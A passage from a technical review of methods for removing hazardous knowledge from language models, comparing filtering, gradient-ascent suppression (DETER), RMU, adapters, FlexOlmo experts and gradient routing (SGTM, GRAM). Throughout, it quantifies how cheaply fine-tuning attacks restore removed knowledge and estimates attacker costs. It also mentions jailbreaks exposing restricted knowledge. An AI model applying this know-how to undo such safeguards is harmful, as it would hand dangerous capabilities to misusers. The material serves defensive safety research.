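The extra memory stores a second set of running averages of past gradients, which optimizers use to smooth their updates. If pretraining and suppression share one set, each pushes the other's updates in the wrong direction. In a test with a 224-million-parameter model, sharing the averages raised the loss on biology papers by 54, compared with 2 when they were separate. Sharing also appeared to suppress medicine more strongly at first, but a few fine-tuning steps removed nearly all of that extra loss, and the model ended up less resistant to fine-tuning than the one with separate averages.

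Glarou and Jaggi tried six alternatives to gradient ascent at a small scale, and none gave a better balance of resistance and general ability, even though gradient ascent has a bad reputation in unlearning. The alternatives included training the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens and training it to imitate an early version of itself. They suggest that gradient ascent works here because it only makes the real medical text less likely, while ordinary training determines what the model predicts instead.

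### Twenty times a very small number

Glarou and Jaggi repeated Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test and again tuned the attack separately for each model. The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
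| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. RMU required less than 50% more, even though Glarou and Jaggi gave it the same number of medical tokens, searched for its best settings and allowed somewhat more damage to general capabilities.

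The timing of suppression seems to explain much of the difference. At 521 million parameters, gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining made the model 1.06 times as resistant as filtering alone did. Gradient ascent during pretraining made it 13.5 times as resistant, at similar or lower general loss.

These token counts are tiny compared with pretraining. The largest model trained on roughly 20.6 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Undoing document filtering took 0.10 million tokens, about 0.0005% of that total, and undoing DETER took 2.09 million, about 0.01%. Each fine-tuning update used 40,960 tokens, so an attacker needed two or three updates to undo document filtering and about 51 to undo DETER. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could do either. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that they were enough to undo every method tested.

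The first column also shows that a widening gap in loss is weak evidence of resistance to attacks. Between the smallest model and the largest, pretraining grew about ninefold, but the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell slightly. As a share of pretraining, it fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level. The results for DETER are more encouraging because the absolute amount of fine-tuning needed to undo it rose fivefold, even though the largest model used a weaker suppression setting. Whether that continues in larger models is unknown.

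Token filtering does less well in this table than in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal needed almost nine times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller, and their document filter was set to catch almost everything, which probably left less for a token filter to improve on. The two studies also used different optimizers. The RMU results are easier to reconcile. Rathi and Radford found that RMU did worse than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of filtering and found that it helped a little.

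### What suppression did to the rest of the model

DETER damages the model's performance on medical text much more than document filtering does. Before fine-tuning, filtering raised the largest model's loss on PubMed papers by 0.21, while DETER raised it by 8.04. An increase of 8.04 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 3,000 times less probability than the unfiltered model does. The suppression set contained no PubMed papers, so the effect extended well beyond the suppressed web pages.

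The damage elsewhere was smaller. At 1.03 billion parameters, loss on general web text rose by only 0.01 compared with no filtering. Loss on the correct answers to biology exam questions rose by 0.59 with DETER, 0.44 with document filtering and 1.01 with token filtering. At this size, DETER protected more than token filtering and harmed biology performance less, although at 113 million parameters it had harmed biology performance more.

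Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps the same. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining made models harder to retrain than starting at the beginning (16 times harder versus 13.5 times at 521 million parameters), but it harmed biology performance more at that size. They suggest that a model has to develop separate representations of medicine before training can suppress medicine selectively, and that larger models reach this point sooner. Filtering, by contrast, loses much of its value when it starts late.

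Suppression isn't a substitute for filtering. At 113 million parameters, suppression alone made the model harder to retrain, but combining it with filtering made the model much more resistant for the same loss of general ability. Limiting suppression to the medical tokens in each document did somewhat less damage to the model's biology knowledge, but reduced resistance. Nobody has yet combined DETER with token filtering, the obvious next experiment.

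Glarou and Jaggi measured losses, not written answers, and pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance. They also did not test whether a suppressed model can learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford's explanation of refusal may not apply to DETER models, because these models have seen medical text and learned to predict it badly.

### Matching the loss is not relearning medicine

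Glarou and Jaggi also tested the fine-tuned models on medical questions at the point when each matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table shows each model's extra loss on correct answers, relative to the unfiltered model, at 521 million parameters.

| | Before fine-tuning | On matching the PubMed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
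| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

None of the models had caught up. The document-filtered model had become slightly worse at answering medical questions, although it predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did. In two or three updates, it probably learned what a research abstract looks like but very little medicine.

The token counts therefore measure how fast a model adapts to a kind of text, and an attacker who wanted useful answers would need to fine-tune for much longer. Longer fine-tuning also makes DETER's lead look less secure. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the largest models well past the matching point, to about 16 million tokens at 1.03 billion parameters. At the end, the DETER model was still worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, as a defender would want, but it had lost its advantage over the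 token-filtered model.

The two measures do agree for RMU. After about 160,000 tokens, the RMU model's extra loss on medical questions had dropped from 5.35 to 1.63, close to that of the document-filtered model it was built on.

### Why the token counts of different studies don't compare

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their document-filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, while document filtering in the DETER study failed after 0.10 million. The two studies counted different things, so these figures do not show that the first filter was 3,000 times as strong as the second, or that DETER was about 146 times weaker than O'Brien's document filtering.

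| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | About 20.6 billion tokens |
| Forget domain | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| What they measured | Answers to exam questions | Loss on PubMed papers |
| When the attack stopped counting | After a fixed 305 million tokens | When the loss matched the unfiltered model's |
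| Learning rate of the attack | The same for every model | The fastest found for each model |
| Main method compared with filtering | Circuit breaking | RMU |

The most important difference is in what counted as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions as well as the unfiltered one, and stopped while it still scored lower. The 305 million tokens are therefore the length of their attack, not the point at which the defence failed. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict a certain kind of text. Their results on medical questions show that recovering text prediction and recovering question answering can happen far apart, even within a single experiment.

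O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a single, fairly low learning rate, while both later teams searched for the rate that would undo each defence fastest. A better-tuned attack might have closed more of the gap in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, or closed it sooner. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning attacks are hard to compare between papers.

The two figures still aren't comparable when expressed as shares of pretraining, about 0.055% for the 305 million tokens and 0.01% for DETER. The first is the budget that ran out, while the second is the amount of training the model needed to reach a target. The subjects also differ in breadth. A few hundred PubMed papers can improve a model's predictions across much of the medical test text, but an exam on specialised virology tests particular facts that may appear in only a handful of papers.

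The ratios within each study are more trustworthy because the models, data and attack are the same. To compare the studies better, another team could fine-tune the public 6.9-billion-parameter models with a tuned learning rate, record the loss and exam scores together, and see when each one catches up.

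## Adding capability to a filtered base model

A developer who adds the missing knowledge to a filtered model for trusted users faces the same task as an attacker who fine-tunes it. The developer also wants to keep the rest of the model intact and be able to remove the capability later.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* objects that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so each further version needs its own training run. A developer can avoid training each version from scratch by starting from the filtered base model and training only on the added subject.

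### Continued pretraining

The simplest method is to resume pretraining on text about the chosen subject, which changes all the weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawbacks, although its purpose was to let hospitals, publishers and other owners of private data contribute to a shared model without handing over the data.

They pretrained a "public" model with seven billion parameters on one trillion tokens of web text, with news and creative writing removed. They then trained separate copies on news, creative writing, code, mathematics, academic papers, educational text and Reddit posts. Each copy trained on 50 billion tokens, or 5% of the original run. The original run took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, so 5% of it is about 1,800 chip-hours.

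The table shows some of the test scores, including those of two ways of combining the copies or their parts.

| | Mathematics | Code | News writing | MMLU | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| Copy trained on mathematics | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| Copy trained on code | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Copy trained on news | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
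| Branch-Train-Merge | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 52.4 |

Each copy learned the subject it was trained on but forgot others. Training on code reduced the MMLU score almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because learning the new subject overwrites weights that the model used for something else.

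Mixing general text with the specialist text helps. OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained in its final stage on a broad mixture with extra mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 17.4 to 42.6, and its scores on reading and factual questions also rose. A developer adding virology would probably mix in general text too, which would mean training on many tokens unrelated to virology.

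The new knowledge spreads through the whole network, so the developer can't cut it out later. To withdraw the capability, the developer has to go back to a saved copy of the filtered base model. Training a model for every combination of subjects also takes a lot of compute, because seven subjects can be combined in 127 ways. Even if the developer made each model by training one that covers a smaller combination on another 50 billion tokens, the total would be 6.35 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as in the original pretraining run.

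### Adapters

An adapter leaves the base model's weights alone. The usual kind, LoRA, adds a correction to some of the network's weight matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

Training leaves the original matrix, W, fixed and changes only A and B, the two smaller matrices that make up the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

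Training a small adapter instead of all the model's weights saves a lot of memory. It saves less computation, because every training token still has to pass through the full model. A small adapter also has fewer weights in which to store a large new subject.

A developer can easily restore the exact filtered base model by removing the adapter's update, B × A. A server can keep one base model in memory and apply the virology adapter only for approved accounts.

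An attacker with the weights benefits from the same savings, and O'Brien and colleagues used adapters in half of their fine-tuning attacks. An adapter for an open-weight model is also a much smaller file to share than the whole model.

### Separately trained experts

Another option is to train each specialism separately and combine the results when someone uses the model. In Branch-Train-Merge, the developer trains full copies of the base model on different subjects and averages their predictions:

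p(next token) = sum over the models of wᵢ × pᵢ(next token)

Here pᵢ is the probability from model *i*, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A model gets a larger weight if it predicts the user's input well. The developer can withdraw a subject just by leaving out its model, but has to store and run several full-size models.

Averaging predictions can also dilute a specialist's knowledge. When Shi and colleagues combined the predictions of the two models best suited to each input, the mathematics score was 23.1, less than half of what the mathematics copy scored alone. Averaging the copies' weights instead did even worse in a smaller test. Averaging weights also makes a subject harder to remove, since anyone who receives only the averaged model has no separate part to delete.

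FlexOlmo combines the specialists inside the network. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token:

layer output = sum over the selected experts of (router weight × expert's output)

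Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. Shi and colleagues needed experts that would work together even though their owners trained them separately. Each owner starts with two copies of the public model's feedforward networks, freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on the private data. All the experts therefore learn to work alongside the same frozen public network. In a test with four experts, skipping this step lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9.

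The router also has to work without joint training. It stores a list of numbers for each expert and scores the expert by how closely that list matches the current token's activations. Each owner trains its own expert's list, and combining the experts only requires putting the lists together. But during training, each expert is compared only with the public network, not with the other experts. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a little from each new expert's score, so that the router uses the public network unless another expert fits clearly better.

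The finished model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, almost three times as many as the original seven-billion-parameter model uses. Its average score was 10% higher than Branch-Train-Merge's. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their table (42.4 and 52.4) give 24%.

In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice as much training compute as FlexOlmo, and 46.3 with the same amount.

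### What remains after an expert is deleted

To remove a subject from FlexOlmo, the developer deletes the expert and its entry in the router. This also removes the influence of the expert's training data, because no other expert trained on it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on unrelated tasks.

Removing the influence of some data does not always remove the related ability. The public model had trained on text without news articles, yet it scored 76.0 on news writing, against 77.7 for the copy trained on 50 billion tokens of news. It had evidently learned most of what the test required from other text. The gap was much larger for code, where the public model scored 1.1 and the copy trained on code scored 21.0.

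A developer therefore has to check that the base model lacks a capability before relying on a removable expert to control it. Specialised virology is probably more like code than news in this respect, because the necessary facts appear in relatively few documents. But Shi and colleagues did not study dangerous subjects or test how quickly fine-tuning would restore a deleted expert's abilities.

Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its training text. Shi and colleagues tested 10,000 mathematics documents and recovered 0.7% of them nearly word for word from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% from the public model. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training methods that formally limit such leaks. A laboratory with restricted research papers would have the same reason to use these methods.

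### A restricted document store

The document store that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for trusted users requires no further training. The developer collects documents, and a search tool puts relevant passages into approved users' prompts. The developer can withdraw a user's access with one change to their account. The developer pays to collect and secure the documents and to process the longer prompts.

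O'Brien and colleagues proposed the system in a footnote but did not build it. Their open-book test supports the idea, but the store seems best suited to questions that a few passages can answer. A project that depends on a whole field's background knowledge may need more text than fits in a prompt.

The store also conflicts with one of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested. Circuit breaking made filtered models unreliable on biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, so the documents would help a trusted user's model much less. O'Brien and colleagues implemented circuit breaking as a set of adapters, so a developer serving the model could apply them for the public and leave them off for trusted users.

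If the store contains only published papers, an outsider who finds the same papers can paste them into a prompt and get much the same help from the public version. The restriction therefore matters most when the documents are secret or hard to find and select.

### How cheaply a developer can restore a subject

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. As evidence that the company could restore the removed text efficiently, they cite the experiment in which filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

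In that experiment, models of up to 521 million parameters first trained on everything, and the researchers then began masking medical tokens at different points in training. They never added medical text back, but the result suggests that a model learns much of its medicine from only part of the available text, so a developer might not have to restore everything the filter removed.

The exact size of this effect may not carry over to adding a subject to a finished model. For the largest of these models, 40% of training was about four billion tokens of mixed text, far more than a typical fine-tuning run. The order of the text may also matter. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, so early text changed the weights more than late text did. A developer adding a subject to a finished model could raise the learning rate again, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their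 last 50 billion tokens, but the timing experiment did not test this.

A direct test would be to filter the pretraining data from the start, train the finished models on increasing amounts of medical text, and record how much they need to match unfiltered models on medical questions. The closest evidence comes from Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning attacks, in which a filtered model soon predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one but still did worse on medical questions. A developer adding medical knowledge with the same text and method would get the same result.

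### The developer's costs and the attacker's

Any method that makes it easy for the developer to add capability also makes it easy for anyone else who has the weights and suitable data. If the developer serves the model without releasing its weights, outsiders can't train it unless the developer lets them. With an open-weight model, the developer's remaining advantages are data, hardware and skill.

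The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of the costs. The table uses an illustrative price of $3 per hour for one chip. O'Brien and colleagues take the last figure from Li and colleagues.

| | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model | 550 billion | 15,632 | About $47,000 |
| Fine-tuning it on the WMDP biology papers | 305 million | 34 | About $100 |
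| Making the WMDP datasets and tests | – | – | Over $200,000 |

On these figures, the data cost about 2,000 times as much as the computation. The fine-tuning did not fully restore the missing knowledge, so an attacker would need to do more of it. A run 100 times as long would still cost only about $10,000, but it would train the model on each of the 24,453 papers 200 times. That much repetition would probably add little, so the supply of useful text would limit the attacker more than the price of computation.

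The $200,000 overstates what an attacker would need to spend on a comparable biology collection, because it also covers the other WMDP subjects and the exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. The WMDP papers were already public, so much of the effort presumably went into choosing them and writing the questions. Real weapons information could be much harder to assemble, but O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns.

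Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so for a model 100 times as large, the short run would cost about $10,000 and the long one about $1 million. The price of the data would stay the same. Data looks like the main barrier for a seven-billion-parameter model, but compute could become the main barrier for a very large one if the attacker needs a long run.

One group can overcome either barrier for others. A group that assembles a good dataset can share it, and a group that restores the capability can publish the changed weights, so that others need neither the data nor the training. A developer deciding whether to release a filtered model should therefore consider the most capable group likely to share its results, as well as the typical person who downloads it.

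The developer's advantage in data may also be smaller than it seems. The removed text seems to teach a model less than a selected collection does, so to build a strong specialist version, the developer may have to pay experts to choose the material, as an attacker would.

### Trusted access in 2026

AI companies already give some users more capability than others, but mostly without changing what the model knows. Anthropic describes the usual safeguards as training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. A company can relax these for vetted users. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a public version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The company plans to expand access and loosen those safeguards through a programme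 called Daybreak.

This arrangement is convenient because the company trains only one model and can approve a user or change a rule without retraining it. A classifier can allow a student's question about how vaccines work while blocking a request for help with a weapon. But a successful jailbreak of the public version can still expose the restricted knowledge.

Jailbreaking a filtered public version would expose much less hazardous knowledge. Anyone who stole only that version's weights would have to find data and restore the capability themselves. The trusted version would still need strong protection, including against approved users who misuse it or share their accounts.

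Filtering would also deny ordinary users some useful knowledge. A filtered model can't teach a nurse virology that was removed to keep it from attackers, so more people with harmless questions would need trusted access. The company would also have to test and maintain a second model, or at least an adapter or expert module.

The public version would still need classifiers, since users can supply the missing facts. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to make misuse easier for classifiers to detect, because a capable model that lacks the knowledge would have to work through a dangerous problem at length in its written reasoning, which gives a classifier more text to examine.

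Filtering is less promising for the cyber features that OpenAI restricts in Astra, because the public version needs much of the same programming skill for everyday tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. For those capabilities, companies would still have to rely on refusals, classifiers and checks on who is using the model.

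## Separable modules trained alongside the general model

A developer can also teach the model everything in one pretraining run while steering the restricted knowledge into weights that can be deleted later. The run produces the full model, and deleting those weights leaves something close to a filtered model. This is difficult because ordinary training spreads what a model learns across the whole network.

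### Controlling which weights learn

DEMix, a 2022 design, gives each domain its own feedforward networks, all the same size, and uses only the matching ones for each text. A developer can remove a domain by deleting its networks. But each domain's networks learn only from that domain's text, so every set has to learn the basics of the language again, and a set for a rare subject has little text to learn from. When Roland and colleagues trained a DEMix model on children's stories, its compute ratio on the general topics was only 0.25, meaning that an ordinary model had been just as good a quarter of the way through training. The ratio was 0.18 on the rarer topics that the model was supposed to keep.

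Gradient routing avoids this by letting all subjects use one large general network. Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, moving it in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies some gradients by zero, depending on the subject of the text, so that the corresponding weights stay where they are:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

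The mask is 1 for weights that should learn from the text and 0 for the others. In a hypothetical network with one general weight and one virology weight, a batch of virology text gives both weights a gradient of −1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | General weight | Virology weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the virology batch | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After it, with ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After it, with gradient routing | 0.50 | 0.20 |

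If the developer now sets the virology weight to zero, the ordinary network keeps half of what it learned from the batch, because that half is stored in its general weight, while the routed network keeps none of it.

The original 2024 version of gradient routing blocked the gradients of activations instead of weights. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, layer by layer, so blocking them at one point also changes the gradients of earlier layers. This disrupted training, and the method still let restricted text update some of the general weights. In a later test on Wikipedia, a model trained this way finished with about the same losses as a filtered model one fifth of the way through training.

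### Selective Gradient Masking

Igor Shilov and colleagues described an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, in December 2025. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and only then sets some of them to zero, so it doesn't disturb the others. It reserves a small part of every layer for the restricted subject, in this case biology, and treats three kinds of text differently:

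| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as general | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Switching the biology weights off during training on text labelled as general prepares the model to work without them. The developer leaves text unlabelled when unsure of its subject.

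The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the units of the layer's attention part) and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons. For comparison, they trained models on data from the weak filter, which removed biology articles, and the strict filter, which also removed neighbouring sciences. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model's loss.

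| | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM, biology weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did much less damage to the neighbouring sciences. On general knowledge, however, the SGTM model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute (the paper also gives this figure as 6%). It fell further behind the filtered models, which beat the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they used the compute saved on biology to train on more general text. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a better trade-off for SGTM than for filtering, but it compares models at the same level of general knowledge, which SGTM needs more compute to reach.

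SGTM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's. This took 13 million biology tokens for a model treated with RMU, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million for both the strictly filtered model and SGTM. For the last two, an attacker would have needed about two thirds as much biology text as the 137 million or so tokens in the whole corpus.

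A model that is worse at everything might also relearn removed knowledge more slowly. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models' general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn the removed knowledge as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that deleting the weights had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

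With the biology weights still in place, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, so a trusted user would have gained little from it. The researchers improved this by reserving 256 neurons per layer and letting biology text also update some shared weights, including those that represent each token at the input. The full model then matched an ordinary one trained with 30% less compute. Turning the biology weights off increased that shortfall to 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. A developer who wants both a capable full model and a safe reduced one may therefore have to accept weaker removal than filtering gives.

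### Restricted text that nobody labelled

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in the ordinary way. Gradient routing might seem to have the same weakness, since unlabelled text updates all the weights. To find out, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and hid some of the Spanish among the unlabelled text. They then deleted the Spanish weights and measured what they call leakage:

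leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition. The model's leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and leakage fell as the researchers increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

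The usual explanation is an effect called absorption. Labelled Spanish text trains the reserved weights to process some Spanish early on. Those weights then respond to unlabelled Spanish text too, so training on it mostly adjusts them instead of the general weights. Gradients measured in a trained model with no masking support this explanation. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients on the reserved weights than English text did.

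Spanish is an easy case, though, because most of its words never appear in English stories, whereas a virology paper shares most of its vocabulary with other biology papers. The method also made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the SGTM model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

### How GRAM works

SGTM separates one subject from everything else. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that separates several subjects at once, and tested it on larger models. They called it GR-MoE in an earlier abstract.

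GRAM adds extra neurons to the feedforward part of every layer, in groups called modules, with one module per restricted subject. In the version with 800 million parameters, the general network has 6,400 neurons in each layer and each of the four modules has 640. For an input *x*, the layer computes:

output = general(*x*) + m₁ × module₁(*x*) + m₂ × module₂(*x*) + m₃ × module₃(*x*) + m₄ × module₄(*x*)

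Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the text determines which module is on during training, and the developer chooses afterwards. GRAM has no router, unlike FlexOlmo.

When the model trains on virology text, the general network and the virology module make predictions together. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches also update the general weights, which include the attention layers. In the 800-million-parameter model, training froze the general weights on a random half of the virology batches.

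Freezing the general weights every time the model trains on a virology paper would isolate virology better, but those weights could not then learn other things from the papers, such as how scientists write. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off in compute ratios, using a small model trained on children's stories in which some topics stood in for restricted subjects.

| | General weights always frozen on restricted text | Never frozen |
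|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Restricted topics, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Restricted topics, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

With no freezing at all, deleting a module removes little, and fine-tuning brings nearly all of it back.

General text always updates the general weights. On some general batches (a fifth of them in the larger model), the program also switches on a randomly chosen module and trains it, so a module meant for virology learns some general material. Without this training, switching on a module makes the model worse on general topics. In the story model, with no such training, the compute ratio on general topics was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. When the program switched on a random module for about half of the general batches, the ratio was about 0.93 either way. When it did so for every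 general batch, the general network came to depend on having a module on, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

A developer can also set m between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised m, the model's performance on that subject improved steadily, while its general performance stayed the same. In principle, this would allow partial access to a subject.

### The test on children's stories

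For the main story experiment, the researchers used about two million short stories that a language model had written and labelled with 48 topics. They gave each of four topics (deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions) its own module and treated the other 44 as general. They trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters, plus five models on filtered data. The data for one of these five excluded all four topics, and the data for each of the others included only one of the four.

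The effect is easy to see in one test, where the models continued a story about a boy called Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring noise. In GRAM's continuation, he met a small alien with big round eyes when the alien module was on, and found tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The model trained on data with alien stories filtered out also produced a story with a robot.

The compute ratios also match closely. The table uses figures from Roland and colleagues to compare GRAM, with all four modules off, to the model trained on none of the four topics.

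| | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Aliens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM shares filtering's failures as well as its successes. Neither method greatly reduced a model's ability to predict stories about bygone eras, presumably because a model can learn from stories on other topics nearly everything it needs to predict them.

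The researchers also increased the number of restricted topics from four to 20 but kept their combined share of the training text at 20%. General performance stayed at about 0.88, performance on topics with their module on stayed at about 0.9, and performance on removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. Removal became slightly weaker with more topics because each module had less text to learn from.

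### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted data was about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in the general data so that a model could learn the format of a paper from them. Otherwise, a module might have seemed to contain knowledge of virology when it mostly contained the format of journal articles.

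The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, adapters and MaxEnt unlearning. For filtering, they trained five models, one on the general data alone and four on the general data plus one restricted subject each. For adapters, they trained a base model on the general data, froze it and trained one adapter per subject, each with as many weights as a GRAM module. They applied MaxEnt unlearning to a model trained on all the data.

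The attacker in this test had about half a million tokens from each removed subject, could train on them for up to 200 passes, and kept the best version of the model. The table gives each method's average compute ratio over the same five combinations of subjects.

| | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
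| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning makes up more than 80% of its shortfall, compared with about 19% for GRAM and about 10% each for filtering and adapters. The MaxEnt result agrees with the earlier evidence that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. GRAM's removal is far more durable than MaxEnt's, but slightly less durable than filtering, in which the model never sees the text.

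GRAM has no advantage over adapters on these figures. The adapters removed a little more, resisted the attack better and did as well on the subjects they kept, and the difference on general text is well within the margin of error. They are also simpler to train. Roland and colleagues point out that the test suited adapters, because there was little restricted text to store and each model trained on it in a single phase.

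The filtered models scored surprisingly low on the subjects they kept, given that they were trained on the relevant text. One reason may be that each filtered model was trained on only one restricted subject, while GRAM could learn something about each subject from the others. The way the training program combined small batches may also have lowered the filtered models' scores. In a separate test of a 200-million-parameter model trained on all the data, the same procedure lowered the score on the four subjects to 0.76.

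Filtering also took five times as much training compute as any other method here, and the developer would have to store five models. GRAM's four modules add about 200 million parameters to a single model, roughly a quarter of its size, and only the modules that are switched on have to run.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues found these ratios for GRAM on the three subjects it was supposed to lack:

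| | Compute ratio with the module off |
|---|---|
| Lisp code | 0.07 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 |

The model had almost no knowledge of Lisp left, but it predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model that was three quarters of the way through training. The adapters showed the same pattern, with 0.72 for cybersecurity. Ordinary code and computer science papers seem to teach a model most of what it needs to predict security papers. This is another reason to doubt that removing hacking knowledge would work as well as removing virology. But loss on research papers is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

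### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers then repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the data with model size from about one billion to 100 billion tokens. This time they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The table shows the smallest model, the largest and one in between.

| | 50 million | 800 million | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subjects, filtering | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
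| Removed subjects, adapters | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Removed subjects, GRAM | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
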